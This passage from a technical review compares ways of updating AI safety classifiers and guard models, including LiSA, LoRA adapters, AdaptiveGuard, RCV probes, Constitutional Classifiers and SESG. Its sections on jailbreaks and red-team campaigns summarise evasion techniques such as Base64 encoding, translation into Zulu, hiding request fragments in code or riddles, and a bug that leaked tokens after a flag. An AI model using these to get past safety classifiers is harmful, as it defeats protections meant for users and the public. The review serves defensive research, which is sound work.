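People seem to change their own rules slowly. *Multilingual Content Moderation* (2023) tracked the written rules of Reddit communities for seven and a half months and found that communities edited fewer than 0.93% of them per week. One community replaced "No politicians, no CEOs" with a ban on politicians, employers, landlords and police. These rules are written for people, not software, but the low edit rate suggests that a limit of a few changes per revision may be realistic.

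### Rules laid over a fixed model

Rules can also correct a classifier instead of replacing it. In *User Driven Model Adjustment via Boolean Rule Explanations*, Daly, Mattetti and colleagues (2022) leave the trained model unchanged and show the user rules that approximate its decisions. In their example, a lender approves applicants who are over 30, earn more than 50,000 and have a master's degree. If the lender lowers the age limit to 26, the user edits the number and the change applies at once. For an applicant aged 28, the software changes the age to just past the old limit and runs the model again, so the decision still reflects everything else the model has learned.

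The operator can then accept the model's second answer or impose the verdict in the edited rule. Daly and colleagues compared the two options on four small datasets, with a program simulating the user. Accepting the model's answer usually worked better. Imposing the rule worked better for tic-tac-toe, where exact rules determine the outcome, and when the model had learned from only 2% of the data. Content policies are rarely as exact as the rules of tic-tac-toe, which is a reason to let the model influence the verdict. But a reviewer who reads the edited rule then can't be sure that it will decide the case. The method also assumes that no two rules conflict, so a real system would need to check for conflicts.

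### How LiSA learns from error reports

*LiSA* (Lifelong Safety Adaptation; Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, May 2026) describes a guard for AI agents that decides, for example, whether an agent may pass on a fact about someone. The guard is a small language model that never changes. It reads rules that a program learns, and only these rules are updated.

1. During the day, the guard allows or refuses actions, and users report some of its mistakes.
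2. At the end of the day, a larger language model reads the new reports and writes up to three broad rules. One such rule allows people in confidential jobs to share public information, such as event schedules.
3. LiSA groups similar broad rules, old and new, and keeps one from each group word for word.
4. It also groups similar cases. If a group contains both cases to allow and cases to refuse, a single broad rule would get some of them wrong, so LiSA adds narrower local rules for each side.
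5. When a new case arrives, LiSA looks for rules that resemble it and drops any broad rule that lacks enough evidence. At most two broad and two local rules remain.
6. The guard reads these rules along with similar past cases, decides whether each rule applies, and gives its verdict. If no rule remains, it judges the case without them.

Local rules capture distinctions that a broad rule would miss. In one group of cases, mentioning that a friend had attended a public lecture was acceptable if it was an ordinary talk, but not if the event was linked to a fringe group with radical beliefs.

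### How much evidence a broad rule needs

For each broad rule, LiSA counts the reports that support it (s) and the reports that contradict it (c). It uses these counts to estimate the rule's reliability, the probability that the rule is right about a new case. Before any reports arrive, LiSA treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The reports change this to a Beta(1 + s, 1 + c) distribution, which narrows as evidence accumulates. LiSA doesn't use the simpler score s ÷ (s + c) because it would give a rule 100% after a single supporting report.

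LiSA then takes the 5% quantile of that curve, the value that the true reliability has a 95% chance of exceeding. With no contradictions, the chance that the reliability is below x is x raised to the power s + 1. Setting that equal to 0.05 gives:

lower bound = 0.05^(1/(s + 1))

| Supporting reports, no contradictions | Lower bound |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0.549 |
| 5 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 0.76 |
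| 20 | 0.87 |

The default threshold is 0.55, so with no contradictions, a rule with four supporting reports just fails and one with five passes. A rule needs about seven supporting reports if it has one contradiction, and about 15 if it has five. Operators can set separate thresholds for rules that allow and rules that refuse, but Kim and colleagues don't claim to have shown that this controls the balance of errors.

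The formula is sound, but its counts are less reliable than they look because a new rule's counts come from all of that day's reports, whatever their subject. If users report eight mistakes in a day, and the guard should have allowed the action in seven of them, any new rule that recommends allowing something starts with seven supporting reports and one contradicting report. The rule passes the threshold immediately, even if only one report was relevant to it.

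Merging similar rules adds their counts together, which can inflate them further. One published rule has 170 supporting reports and two contradictions. The longest simulations had 500 cases, and users reported only mistakes, so 172 separate reports would mean that the guard got more than a third of all cases wrong. More likely, LiSA counted some reports several times. For the bound to reflect the actual evidence for a rule, an operator would need to count only the reports that concern that rule, each of them once.

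### Results with correct and incorrect reports

Kim and colleagues simulated deployment with three benchmarks. PrivacyLens+ and ConFaide+ test whether sharing information is appropriate in a given context, and AgentHarm covers harmful requests to agents. The guard handled 50 cases a day for ten days on the first two and 60 a day for five days on the third. After each day's update, the researchers tested the guard on cases that LiSA never learned from.

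The researchers compared LiSA with the unadapted guard and three other methods: AGrail, which maintains a safety checklist; Synapse, which retrieves similar past cases with their corrected labels; and their adapted version of ReasoningBank, which writes broad rules but has no local rules or evidence threshold. To imitate unreliable users, they also flipped 10% or 20% of the reported labels at random. The scores below are the average F1 for the two labels on the last day, with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as the guard.

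| Method | Correct labels | 10% flipped | 20% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 81.8% | 81.8% | 81.8% |
| AGrail | 85.7% | 84.6% | 83.2% |
| Synapse | 89.1% | 87.8% | 86.3% |
| ReasoningBank | 93.6% | 88.2% | 85.7% |
| LiSA | 96.2% | 93.3% | 91.7% |

ReasoningBank fell furthest because one wrong label can shape a broad rule that affects many decisions, while a wrongly labelled case in Synapse affects only similar cases. LiSA's evidence threshold limits this damage. When 20% of labels were flipped, LiSA scored 85.4% without the threshold and 88.3% with simple accuracy in place of the Beta bound. With correct labels, removing the threshold barely lowered the score (to 95.9%), and removing the local rules lowered it more (to 93.1%).

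The gains are substantial for a system that never retrains its guard. However, flipping labels is an odd way to simulate unreliable users. The simulation generated reports only when the guard was wrong, and there are only two labels, so a flipped report lists the guard's wrong verdict as the correct one. A mistaken user would more often complain about a correct decision. The simulation included no such complaints, and no users who coordinated false ones.

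The quality of the rules also depends on the model that writes them. When Flash-Lite wrote the rules instead of the much larger Gemini 3.1 Pro, LiSA's score on correct labels dropped from 96.2% to 91.5%. A weak rule can stay in use for a long time because few reports arrive to correct it.

### What a reviewer would face after a refresh

A person could read three new broad rules a day. LiSA has no step for human approval, but an operator could add one before the new rules take effect, similar to the independent review in Uber's process.

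LiSA's updates are hard to review because it regroups all the broad rules and regenerates the local ones at every refresh, rather than just adding new rules to the old. Kim and colleagues have a good reason for this, because if LiSA only added rules, they would overlap more and more, and the result would depend on the order in which reports arrived. But a new rule can shift the centre of a group, so that LiSA picks a different member to represent it. The reviewer then sees one rule replaced by another, although no report contradicted the old one. LiSA also carries over evidence gathered in use only if a rule's exact wording survives, so a change of wording can push a well-tested rule back below the threshold. The paper doesn't report how many rules change at a typical refresh.

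A penalty for change would help here. LiSA could keep the old wording for as long as that rule remains in the group, so the reviewer would see a new sentence only when the evidence required one. The operator would also need to list the rules that have crossed the threshold since the last version, because a rule can go unused for days and then take effect when a fifth report arrives, with no change in its wording.

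Local rules are harder to review than broad ones. They come in opposing pairs that cover the same kind of case, so they overlap by design, and a template assembles their text from case details. One published pair includes the distinguishing detail that "Emily expressed concern" in some cases while Sarah shared her growing fears in others. A reviewer could hardly predict a verdict from that. Still, the local rules contributed more than the evidence threshold when the labels were correct.

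A model still has to interpret the rules, as it would a hand-written policy. The guard may apply each rule, skip it, let a narrower one override it, or mark its fit as uncertain. *Safeguarding Decentralized Social Media* (2024) found that language models may fall back on generally accepted norms when a rule is little more than "be good". AutoModerator has the opposite weakness, since it applies rules literally and can't tell a slur from a quotation of one. LiSA does at least ask the guard to list its decision on each rule before giving a verdict, so an operator could log those lists and look for rules that the guard keeps skipping.

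## The case for adding a small trained part to a fixed classifier

Some distinctions, like those behind LiSA's awkward local rules, are easier to show than to put into words. A small trained part added to a fixed classifier can learn them directly from labelled examples.

Adding a small trained part to a fixed classifier is a form of incremental learning, in which a model learns from new data as it arrives instead of being retrained on all the data. The argument for small additions is that each update should change as few parameters as possible. Training then takes little compute and may need only a few hundred labels. The old classifier stays intact, so an operator can restore it exactly by deleting the addition.

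### Why new training can damage old abilities

A neural network stores everything it has learned in the same set of weights. Training it on a new kind of attack adjusts those weights to reduce mistakes on the new examples, and nothing in ordinary training protects the network's earlier abilities. Researchers call the loss of those abilities catastrophic forgetting. *Can Spectral-Clipping Enable Better Learning While Forgetting Less for Low-Rank Adaptation?* (2026) cites work on it from as early as 1989.

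One remedy is replay, which mixes old examples into the new training data. It works only if the operator still has the old examples, and many platforms delete theirs. Another is to penalise changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks:

cost = mistakes on new examples + λ × sum of [importance × (new weight − old weight)²]

The best-known version is Elastic Weight Consolidation. It needs an estimate of each weight's importance, and the operator has to choose λ.

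A low-rank adapter avoids changing the old weights at all. Consider one weight matrix, W, that turns 4,096 numbers into another 4,096. It has 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 weights. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes W and adds the product of two thin matrices:

new weights = W + B × A

At rank 8, matrix A condenses the 4,096 inputs to 8 numbers, and matrix B expands those 8 numbers to 4,096 outputs. Each matrix has 8 × 4,096 = 32,768 weights, so the operator trains 65,536 weights, or 1/256 as many as in the original matrix W. To remove the adapter, the operator leaves out B × A. However, B × A is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and can shift every entry of W, so an adapter with few parameters can still affect every item the classifier reads.

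### How much adapters forget

In *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning*, Pandey (2026) trained BERT, a small language model, on four text classification tasks in turn. Forgetting is a task's accuracy just after the model learned it, minus its accuracy after later training.

| Method | Average forgetting | Final average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
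| Full fine-tuning | 19.9 points | 64.5% |
| Weight penalty (best setting) | 15.5 points | 67.0% |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 0.6 points | 59.5% |

LoRA forgot almost nothing but finished with the lowest accuracy. The averages imply that full fine-tuning reached about 79% on each task just after learning it, while LoRA reached only about 60%, so LoRA had less to forget. Pandey used the same learning rate for both, which may have lowered LoRA's accuracy, since adapters usually need a higher one. The experiment also suggests that freezing parameters matters more for preventing forgetting than the low-rank design. Forgetting dropped sharply when more than about 95% of the parameters were frozen, and training only the final classification layer prevented it about as well as LoRA.

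Other results are less favourable. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) notes that LoRA often, but not always, forgets less than full fine-tuning. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), researchers taught a model 1,000 trivia facts in sequence, and both LoRA and full fine-tuning caused catastrophic forgetting on other tests. LoRA can cause forgetting even though it leaves the old weights unchanged, because the model in use combines those weights with the adapter. An operator can always restore the old behaviour by removing the adapter, but the updated classifier may not preserve it.

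### Updating from a single example

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) made an early case for fast updates in *Rapid Response*, a paper on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a chatbot produce content that its developers trained it to refuse. Attackers had broken even strong defences within hours of release, so the researchers proposed accepting that some jailbreaks will succeed, spotting them afterwards and quickly updating the classifier that screens prompts.

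A single successful jailbreak is very little to train on. The researchers had a language model write 1,000 variants for each kind of attack, keeping the style but changing the harmful request. They then compared five ways of using the variants against six kinds of attack, including these three:

- A language model wrote text patterns that match the attacks, which is close to learning readable rules.
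- A small classifier learned to recognise the attacks from embeddings, lists of numbers that represent each prompt.
- The guard model, Llama Guard 2, received further training.

Given one example of each kind of attack, the retrained guard cut the success rate of similar attacks by 99.6%, and that of altered versions it had not trained on by 93.6%. The text patterns cut the success rate of similar attacks more than fifteenfold, but they and the small classifier were less effective against altered versions. This supports training over writing rules, but it doesn't show that the smallest trained part is best. About 12% of attacks got past the retrained guard when it was trained without generated variants, compared with 1.3% when it had all 1,000 variants per attack.

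Peng and colleagues also trained on harmless prompts and set the guard's threshold to keep its refusal rate unchanged. Refusals of harmless prompts then rose very little. However, the harmless training prompts and the test prompts came from the same collection, so refusals could rise more on other traffic. The researchers acknowledge that rapid response may not be enough when a single harmful reply could cause great damage.

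Their experiment assumed that somebody would notice the successful attacks. Later systems have tried to automate that step. For example, LiSA learns rules from users' reports, and AdaptiveGuard looks for unfamiliar prompts.

### AdaptiveGuard: treating the unfamiliar as an attack

For *AdaptiveGuard* (2025), Yang, Fu and colleagues worked with Transurban, a toll-road company whose customer assistant runs on a language model. In a preliminary test, LlamaGuard-8B blocked 72% of harmful prompts written in plain language, but only 12% when the prompts were encoded in Base64. Jailbreaks like these look very different from ordinary prompts, and AdaptiveGuard uses that difference to find them.

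AdaptiveGuard is a small classifier built on GPT-2, with 137 million parameters. It turns each prompt into a list of internal numbers, x. From the training prompts, the researchers calculated the average list for safe prompts and for unsafe ones, and how the numbers normally vary together. AdaptiveGuard then measures how far a new prompt is from each average:

distance = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)]

Here μ is the average and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records the normal variation. With only one number per prompt, this Mahalanobis distance would be the number of standard deviations from the average. The system takes the smaller of the two distances and, in the best-performing setting, flags the prompt if that distance is larger than it is for 99% of the training prompts. The system runs a LoRA update for each flagged prompt and no others, and each update takes about 0.6 seconds.

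The detector found 95.5% of 1,050 jailbreaks of ten kinds, and 96.8% of its flags were correct. These figures imply that it also flagged about 33 of the 954 ordinary prompts, or 3.5%. At the same rates, if only one prompt in a thousand were a jailbreak, then out of every 100,000 prompts the detector would flag about 95 jailbreaks and 3,500 ordinary prompts. Most updates would then start from a harmless prompt, and the published procedure has no step for a person to confirm the label. The update experiments avoided this problem by using only correctly flagged jailbreaks.

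AdaptiveGuard usually reached its best detection rate after two updates, though some attacks took up to 38. After about 50 updates, its F1 on ordinary prompts was 85% to 86%, within 0.4 points of its score before the updates. Yang and colleagues report that full fine-tuning caused more forgetting.

The forgetting test has several gaps. About two thirds of the ordinary test prompts were unsafe, so a classifier that blocked everything would score about 80% on the usual F1 for unsafe content. Every update also taught the classifier to block something. One kind of attack was harmful requests translated into Zulu, but the test included no harmless Zulu messages, so it couldn't show whether the classifier had started blocking messages just for being in Zulu.

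When the researchers measured forgetting, they also reset the model before each new kind of attack. In a separate run, they updated one model on all ten kinds in sequence, and it detected every held-out jailbreak. But they describe testing each kind after training on it and don't mention retesting the earlier kinds at the end.

The detector also depends on attacks looking strange. In *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared it with their own system on threats found in a security company's traffic. The detector flagged none of the prompts for two kinds of misinformation written as ordinary text, and only 20% to 60% of the prompts for four other threats.

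*DriftGuard* monitors a wider set of signals, including the classifier's uncertainty and signs that it is missing more toxic posts. When any signal crosses its limit, the system trains a rank-8 adapter on 800 chosen examples, a quarter of them harmless posts that the classifier is likely to block. On DynaHate, a collection of deliberately difficult hate speech, the update cut the miss rate from 29% to 15%, but the published figures imply that the over-block rate rose from about 63% to 71%. The researchers also set a new threshold for the updated model, aiming to catch 85% of toxic posts, and left the old model's threshold unchanged. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from the new threshold rather than the adapter.

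### Correcting the verdict and leaving the classifier alone

Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, describe a smaller addition that leaves the classifier itself unchanged. Their method, RCV, estimates whether each verdict is wrong under the operator's policy and reverses those that probably are. It uses probes, which can detect information that the classifier computed but did not use in its verdict.

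1. The classifier labels an item safe or unsafe and exposes its internal state, a list of 4,096 numbers in two of the three models tested.
2. The verdict determines which of two probes reads that state. One handles safe verdicts and looks for misses. The other handles unsafe verdicts and looks for wrongful blocks.
3. The probe takes a weighted sum of the numbers, and a calibration step converts it into a probability that the verdict is correct. Among verdicts given a probability of 80%, about 80% should be correct.
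4. If the probability is below one half, RCV flips the verdict.

Safe and unsafe verdicts need separate treatment, as a simple example shows. Suppose that, at a certain raw score, 90% of safe verdicts are correct but only 40% of unsafe ones, and that four fifths of the verdicts are safe. A single calibration would give both kinds a confidence of 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40% = 80%. RCV would then leave all the unsafe verdicts at that score alone, even though 60% of them are wrong. In the experiments, using two probes increased agreement with the policy in all 60 paired comparisons. With two probes in place, separate calibration added almost nothing.

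The researchers tested RCV with three classifiers on two collections of prompts and replies.

| Collection and classifier | Agreement with policy | Share of misses caught | Over-block rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama-Guard-3 | 86.4% → 92.6% | 70% | 4.9% → 8.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, WildGuard | 90.6% → 93.2% | 38% | 12.0% → 6.7% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Beaver | 78.7% → 92.0% | 81% | 1.8% → 8.8% |
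| WildGuardMix, Llama-Guard-3 | 92.3% → 94.3% | 35% | 4.1% → 2.6% |
| WildGuardMix, WildGuard | 93.2% → 94.5% | 29% | 3.8% → 2.6% |
| WildGuardMix, Beaver | 89.8% → 93.3% | 55% | 0.5% → 2.8% |

Agreement rose in all six cases, but over-blocking also rose in three of them. An operator using Beaver on the first collection would catch four fifths of the items it previously missed, but would also block nearly five times as many acceptable items as before.

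RCV can also add a rule to a classifier's policy. The researchers' policy treated a chatbot's agreement to help with a harmful request as a violation, even if the reply contained nothing harmful. Llama-Guard-3 and Beaver had not been trained on that rule and caught fewer violations of it. On the first collection, RCV brought their detection of these violations to within 1.8 points of the level for familiar rules.

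GPT-5-Nano, a language model, produced the reference labels by applying the written policy. Its labels matched human labels on 92% of items in one collection and 93% in the other. RCV is trained to match GPT-5-Nano's labels, including the wrong ones. When Sandoval and Topcu scored the results against human labels instead, agreement still rose in four of the six cases. It fell slightly for Llama-Guard-3 on WildGuardMix, and from 98.7% to 95.7% for WildGuard, which had already been trained on most of that collection.

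### Alarms without labels

The probes can also help an operator notice when traffic has changed. If their error probabilities are well calibrated, the average estimates the error rate without anyone labelling an item. For example, if 1,000 safe verdicts have an average error probability of 3%, about 30 of them should be misses.

The monitor counts how often the estimated probability of a correct verdict falls below 0.5 or 0.95, separately for safe and unsafe verdicts. It compares these counts with those from the first 2,000 items of normal traffic and raises an alarm if the increase persists. However, drift can spoil the calibration this method relies on. If the probes are confidently wrong about a new kind of harm, the counts won't rise.

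To test the alarms, the researchers added one of ten held-out kinds of harm to the traffic and steadily raised its share from zero to 30%. The alarm went off in all 100 runs, typically when the new material made up 11.5% of traffic, by which point about 420 items of it would have arrived. The experiment didn't include an attack that stayed at a low share, such as 1% of traffic. The alarm also went off in 14 of 90 runs with no drift. A standard statistical test on the classifier's own scores detected all 100 changes slightly later but with no false alarms, so an operator doesn't need the probes just to detect drift.

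### What happened in 100 drift episodes

After an alarm, the operator labels 300 items from the changed traffic and refits the probes on them. An acceptance gate then tests the new probes on 300 other labelled items. The probes pass if detection is no more than five points below its level before the drift and over-blocking is no more than five points above its own. If they fail, the operator labels another 300 items and tries again, up to four times. If the probes still fail, the operator fine-tunes the classifier itself.

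Sandoval and Topcu simulated 100 episodes with Llama-Guard-3, ten for each kind of harm. The procedure repaired 79 within the label budget, 64 of them at the first attempt. It used a median of 600 labels, including those for the gate. Without the budget limit, 87 episodes passed, and the other 13 still failed after the researchers had used all the suitable data.

| Change after the 79 repairs | Rose | Unchanged | Fell | Range |
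|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall (share of violations caught) | 44 | 27 | 8 | −4.1 to +9.8 points |
| Over-block rate | 25 | 42 | 12 | −1.3 to +0.9 points |

Over-blocking never rose by as much as one point, which is good evidence that refitting the probes rarely did much harm. The evidence that it repaired anything is weaker. A repair counted as successful if the new probes passed the gate, whether or not they were better than the old ones, and in 35 of the 79 cases recall did not rise. The old probes already caught a median of 79% of violations in the episodes that ended in repair, compared with 71% in those that did not, so some of the successes might have passed without an update.

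The gate is also too small to measure recall precisely. In one episode, its 300 items included only 47 violations, so missing one more violation lowered recall by about two points. The researchers put the standard error at three to seven points, which is about as large as the five-point tolerance.

Fine-tuning, the final step, was used for one episode in which every earlier attempt had failed. The classifier then caught more violations but blocked too many acceptable items in four of five training runs. With refitted probes added, it met the standard in all five runs on a larger test of 2,820 items. But the original classifier with refitted probes also passed that test, so the fine-tuning may not have been necessary.

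Another problem with repeated updates is that the monitor treats the new mix of traffic as normal after each repair. Of five test sequences in which one kind of harm followed another, three ended with a failed repair, and two ended when a new kind of harm arrived without setting off an alarm. In those two, attack material already made up 43% and 54% of the traffic the monitor treated as normal. Without an alarm, nobody labels any items, so an operator would have no way to tell whether the new material was getting through.

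All of this drift was simulated by adding categories from an existing dataset to recorded traffic. The simulation was in English and did not include longer conversations. Real attackers may change several things at once. RCV also needs access to the classifier's internal state, so an operator who rents a classifier from another company usually can't use it.

### What a reviewer can and cannot check

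Each RCV probe for Llama-Guard-3 has only about 4,100 weights, compared with the classifier's eight billion parameters. But a reviewer who opened the file would see numbers attached to unnamed internal features, and couldn't tell from them which posts the new version would block. The 65,536 weights of the adapter for a single matrix are no easier to interpret.

The training examples are easier to check. At 30 seconds each, a person could read all 300 items from one RCV audit in two and a half hours and correct bad labels before they affected the probes. RCV also keeps the classifier's original verdict next to the corrected one, so a reviewer can tell whether a decision came from the classifier or a probe. The flipped verdicts are exactly the disagreement set between the classifier alone and the classifier with probes. Refitting the probes creates another disagreement set, between the old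 probes and the new ones.

The operator has to test whether the new part works on other items, and reliable tests need far more labels than the update does. With 47 violations, the standard error on a recall of 78% is about six points. The larger test has 573 violations, which reduces the standard error to about 1.7 points at the same recall, but the operator has to label 2,820 items.

Removing a single addition is simple, but removal gets harder as updates build on one another. *Representation Drift in Continual Learning* (2026) compares training one adapter continually with merging each adapter into the model before training the next. With merged adapters, an operator who subtracts the third leaves the fourth attached to a model it was never trained with. With a single adapter, as in AdaptiveGuard's run through ten kinds of attack, the effects of all the updates are mixed in the same weights.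 To undo one bad update, the operator then has to restore the snapshot from just before it and repeat every later update they want to keep.

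## The case for retraining in full and judging the result

Full retraining avoids layering updates on top of one another, which makes them hard to separate. If an operator trains every version from the same base model on one complete collection of examples, they can undo a bad update by deleting its examples and retraining, without losing the later updates. But retraining changes all the weights, and nobody can tell what an update did by reading them.

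Supporters of full retraining want people to inspect the policy and examples used for training, and then the trained model's verdicts. Programmers similarly review source code and leave the compiled program unread. The comparison isn't exact, because compiling the same code twice normally gives the same program, whereas two image classifiers that Yan and colleagues trained on identical data disagreed on a tenth of the test images. A reviewer who approves the data therefore still has to test the resulting model.

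### A written list that generates the examples

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic trains its classifiers from a "constitution", which consists of a list of harmful subjects and a list of harmless ones, both in ordinary language. In the version for chemical weapons, the harmful list includes acquiring, producing and dispersing the most tightly controlled chemicals. The harmless list includes school chemistry and the chemistry of cooking. It also includes making fake IDs and running Ponzi schemes, because this classifier covers only chemical weapons. A reader can see from the lists what the classifier should block and what it should ignore.

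The lists become a classifier in four steps:

1. A language model that has no training in refusing harmful requests writes prompts for the entries on both lists, and then replies to them.
2. Another model removes any refusals that slipped in.
3. Programs multiply the remaining examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and wrapping them in known jailbreaks.
4. The team adds a pool of ordinary harmless conversations and trains two classifiers. One reads the user's prompt. The other reads the reply as it appears and can stop it partway.

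To update the classifiers, the team edits a list, generates training examples from it again and retrains. A reviewer can therefore read the change before it affects the weights, and can trace it from the new entry to the examples it produced. In early experiments, the researchers reduced over-blocking by finding harmless subjects that the classifier blocked, adding them to the harmless list and retraining.

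The harmless list also affects how many attacks the classifier catches. When the researchers left out the examples generated from it, robustness to jailbreaks dropped sharply. They think this is probably because the classifier became worse at recognising harmless chemistry, which forces the operator to set a higher threshold. Someone who deleted a few entries about soap and batteries might not expect the change to affect jailbreak detection.

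Sharma and colleagues also compared their trained classifiers, which used Claude 3.5 Haiku, with three versions of a larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that classified content from written instructions. The trained classifiers blocked more jailbreaks, added fewer refusals and cost less to run. This is good evidence for training over prompting, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet is a general model from 2024 that, unlike CoPE, was not trained to follow changing policies.

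The researchers got the best results by starting from a model that had only been pretrained. Starting from the finished assistant worked less well, probably because its safety training had already taught it a broader idea of harm.

### Red-team results and what they cost

For the main test, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 actively participated. They were given ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and asked to find a universal jailbreak, a method that works on nearly any question in a field. They spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more and submitted 113 reports. None contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model gave.

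However, the prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude's website, so it wasn't fit for release. The practical version in the same paper is a different system, with a new constitution, a smaller model and new thresholds. It increased compute by 23.7% and raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 real conversations. It blocked over 95% of generated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. But the researchers tested this version only with automated attacks, as human testers had spent their thousands of hours on the prototype.

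Despite the low average, wrongful blocking is also a problem for specialists. The practical version wrongly blocked 26% of the chemistry questions in GPQA, a very difficult science test, but only 1.5% of those in the easier MMLU. Larger classifiers generally did better, which suggests that the smaller ones weren't good enough at chemistry.

One red-team report at first seemed to show that the prototype had failed completely. The cause was a software error that let up to 128 more tokens reach the user after the classifier had flagged a reply. Nobody could have found that error by reading the constitution or the training data, which is an argument for testing the whole system. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* also mentions that someone found a universal jailbreak during a bug bounty on the first generation.

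Attackers later found they could evade that generation of classifiers by scattering the pieces of a forbidden request through harmless text, such as computer code, or by having the model answer in riddles and code words. Each classifier checked only the prompt or only the reply, so it could miss the connection between them. The 2026 successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaces the pair with an exchange classifier that checks the prompt and reply together.

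The researchers then reduced the compute it needed. In a two-stage version, a small classifier screens all traffic and passes about a tenth of it to a larger one. In the production version, a probe screens the traffic instead and passes on about 5.5%. The table compares the four systems. An attack counts as high-risk if it obtained answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer.

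| System | High-risk attacks found | Attempts | Relative computing cost | Refusals in production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 13 | 695,000 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage version | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Production version | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The fall in cost is very large, but the gain in robustness is less certain because testers found so few attacks. At the two-stage version's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about 1.7 high-risk attacks, so finding one is unremarkable. Even at the last generation's rate, which would produce about 3.7, testers would find one or none about 12% of the time. The systems also guarded different Claude models, and the questions and rewards changed between campaigns. Experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, with considerable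 effort and automated tools.

The switch to an exchange classifier needed no new training method. The researchers took the kind of classifier they already used for prompts and gave it the replies as input too. This change roughly halved the rate of high-risk attacks, but a reviewer who compared only the constitutions would have missed it.

### Checking the examples instead of the weights

Reviewing training data in place of weights works only if the data reflects the policy. *Granite.Trust Policy Tools* (2026), which describes software for turning policies into training data, warns that a model asked only for "unsafe" examples tends to produce ones that fit the notion of safety it was trained on, not the operator's. It may also produce harmless examples where the operator wanted attacks, and training on those leads to over-blocking. Sharma and colleagues ran into a related problem. They left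 automated attacks out of the practical version's training data because the supposedly harmless examples were too close to the forbidden subjects.

Extra checks on the labels can help. *BARRED* (2026) trained three-billion-parameter guard models on examples generated from a written task description. The models matched or beat much larger ones on four tasks, and the researchers found that having several AI models debate the labels was essential to data quality.

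People can also audit such data. Human auditors accepted 95% of the items they checked in *PolicyShiftGuard*'s two image test sets. If a batch of 4,000 training examples were faulty at the same rate, 200 would be bad. A reviewer would want to know whether those 200 were scattered at random or would all train the classifier to make the same mistake.

An operator could also retrain without anyone reading the new examples. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated from February to December 2023. People labelled only the first month. Each week after that, the detector labelled the new prompts itself, added them to its training data and retrained. With the over-block rate held at 0.1%, this cut the miss rate from 4% to 0.3%. Retraining on the detector's own labels worked as well as retraining each week on human labels.

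The result comes from university researchers, not a company describing its own product. It supports frequent retraining, but the test conditions were favourable. Many of the jailbreaks came from a public website, and the researchers sampled them by popularity, so the same attacks could return week after week. They also assumed that attackers didn't know about the detector.

Self-labelling failed on completely new kinds of attack, because a detector that labels a new attack harmless then trains on its own mistake. Piet and colleagues therefore built a separate monitor that combines a suspicious prompt with questions known to be harmful and checks whether the chatbot answers them. The monitor raises too many false alarms to trigger retraining by itself, so they suggest using its alerts to inform human analysts.

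### How SESG trains a new version

Sangfor, a Chinese security company, has people confirm a new threat before any training starts. Its system, SESG (short for Self-Evolving Safety Guardrails), has been the main way of updating its commercial guardrail since April 2026. Ming and colleagues describe each round as follows:

1. The security team confirms either a new jailbreak technique or a new category of harm. It learns of these from customers, its own tests and published research. A program also looks for clusters of at least 30 conversations that are far from anything in the training data. The team writes a short description of the threat, states what does and doesn't count, and attaches at least 30 examples.
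2. Language models generate about 4,000 examples, half harmful and half harmless. For a new technique, they rewrite both harmful and harmless requests in the new style. For a new category, they write harmless examples on the same subject. In the gambling round, for instance, a request for a betting system is harmful and a warning against gambling is not.
3. Another set of checks looks for badly formed examples, wrong labels and gaps in coverage. A language model judges the labels with rules derived from the team's description. Faulty examples go back for repair.
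4. The deployed guardrail classifies each example eight times. SESG keeps every example that it ever gets wrong or is unsure about, and a smaller number of easy ones.
5. SESG trains a fresh model on the new examples together with those kept from all earlier rounds.
6. The new model takes a test, and its scores determine what happens next.

Step 4 corrects a bias in the guardrail's mistakes. Suppose 1,500 of the harmful examples are hard for the guardrail, but only 500 of the harmless ones are. SESG keeps all 2,000, then adds 250 easy harmless examples (half of 500) and 375 easy harmful ones (a quarter of 1,500). It uses the higher rate for the side the guardrail already handles well, partly so that retraining doesn't worsen its performance there.

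In the gambling round, this method reached an F1 of 98.6% with 2,740 examples, compared with 97.3% with all 4,000. In a round on role-play jailbreaks, the two scores were practically equal. Keeping only the difficult examples lowered F1 by about nine points in both rounds. The main benefit of selection is therefore a smaller training set, which matters because every later round trains on it again.

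### What an F1 of 95 allows

SESG's acceptance gate uses F1, which in terms of counts is:

F1 = 2 × caught ÷ (2 × caught + missed + wrongly blocked)

| Result of the test | Next step |
|---|---|
| F1 below 90 on the new threat | Generate new data |
| F1 of at least 95 on the new threat, and no earlier threat down by more than 5 points | Deploy |
| Anything else | Extra training on mistakes, then another test |

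The extra training penalises misses more heavily than wrongful blocks. If the system fails twice, a person takes over.

The gate is easy to understand, but it doesn't limit the miss rate or the over-block rate separately. The role-play test has 1,260 harmful items and 643 harmless ones. A model that caught every harmful item could wrongly block 132 harmless ones, or 21% of them, and still pass the gate with a score of 95. The model Sangfor deployed blocked only 1.7% of the harmless items and missed 2.3% of the harmful ones.

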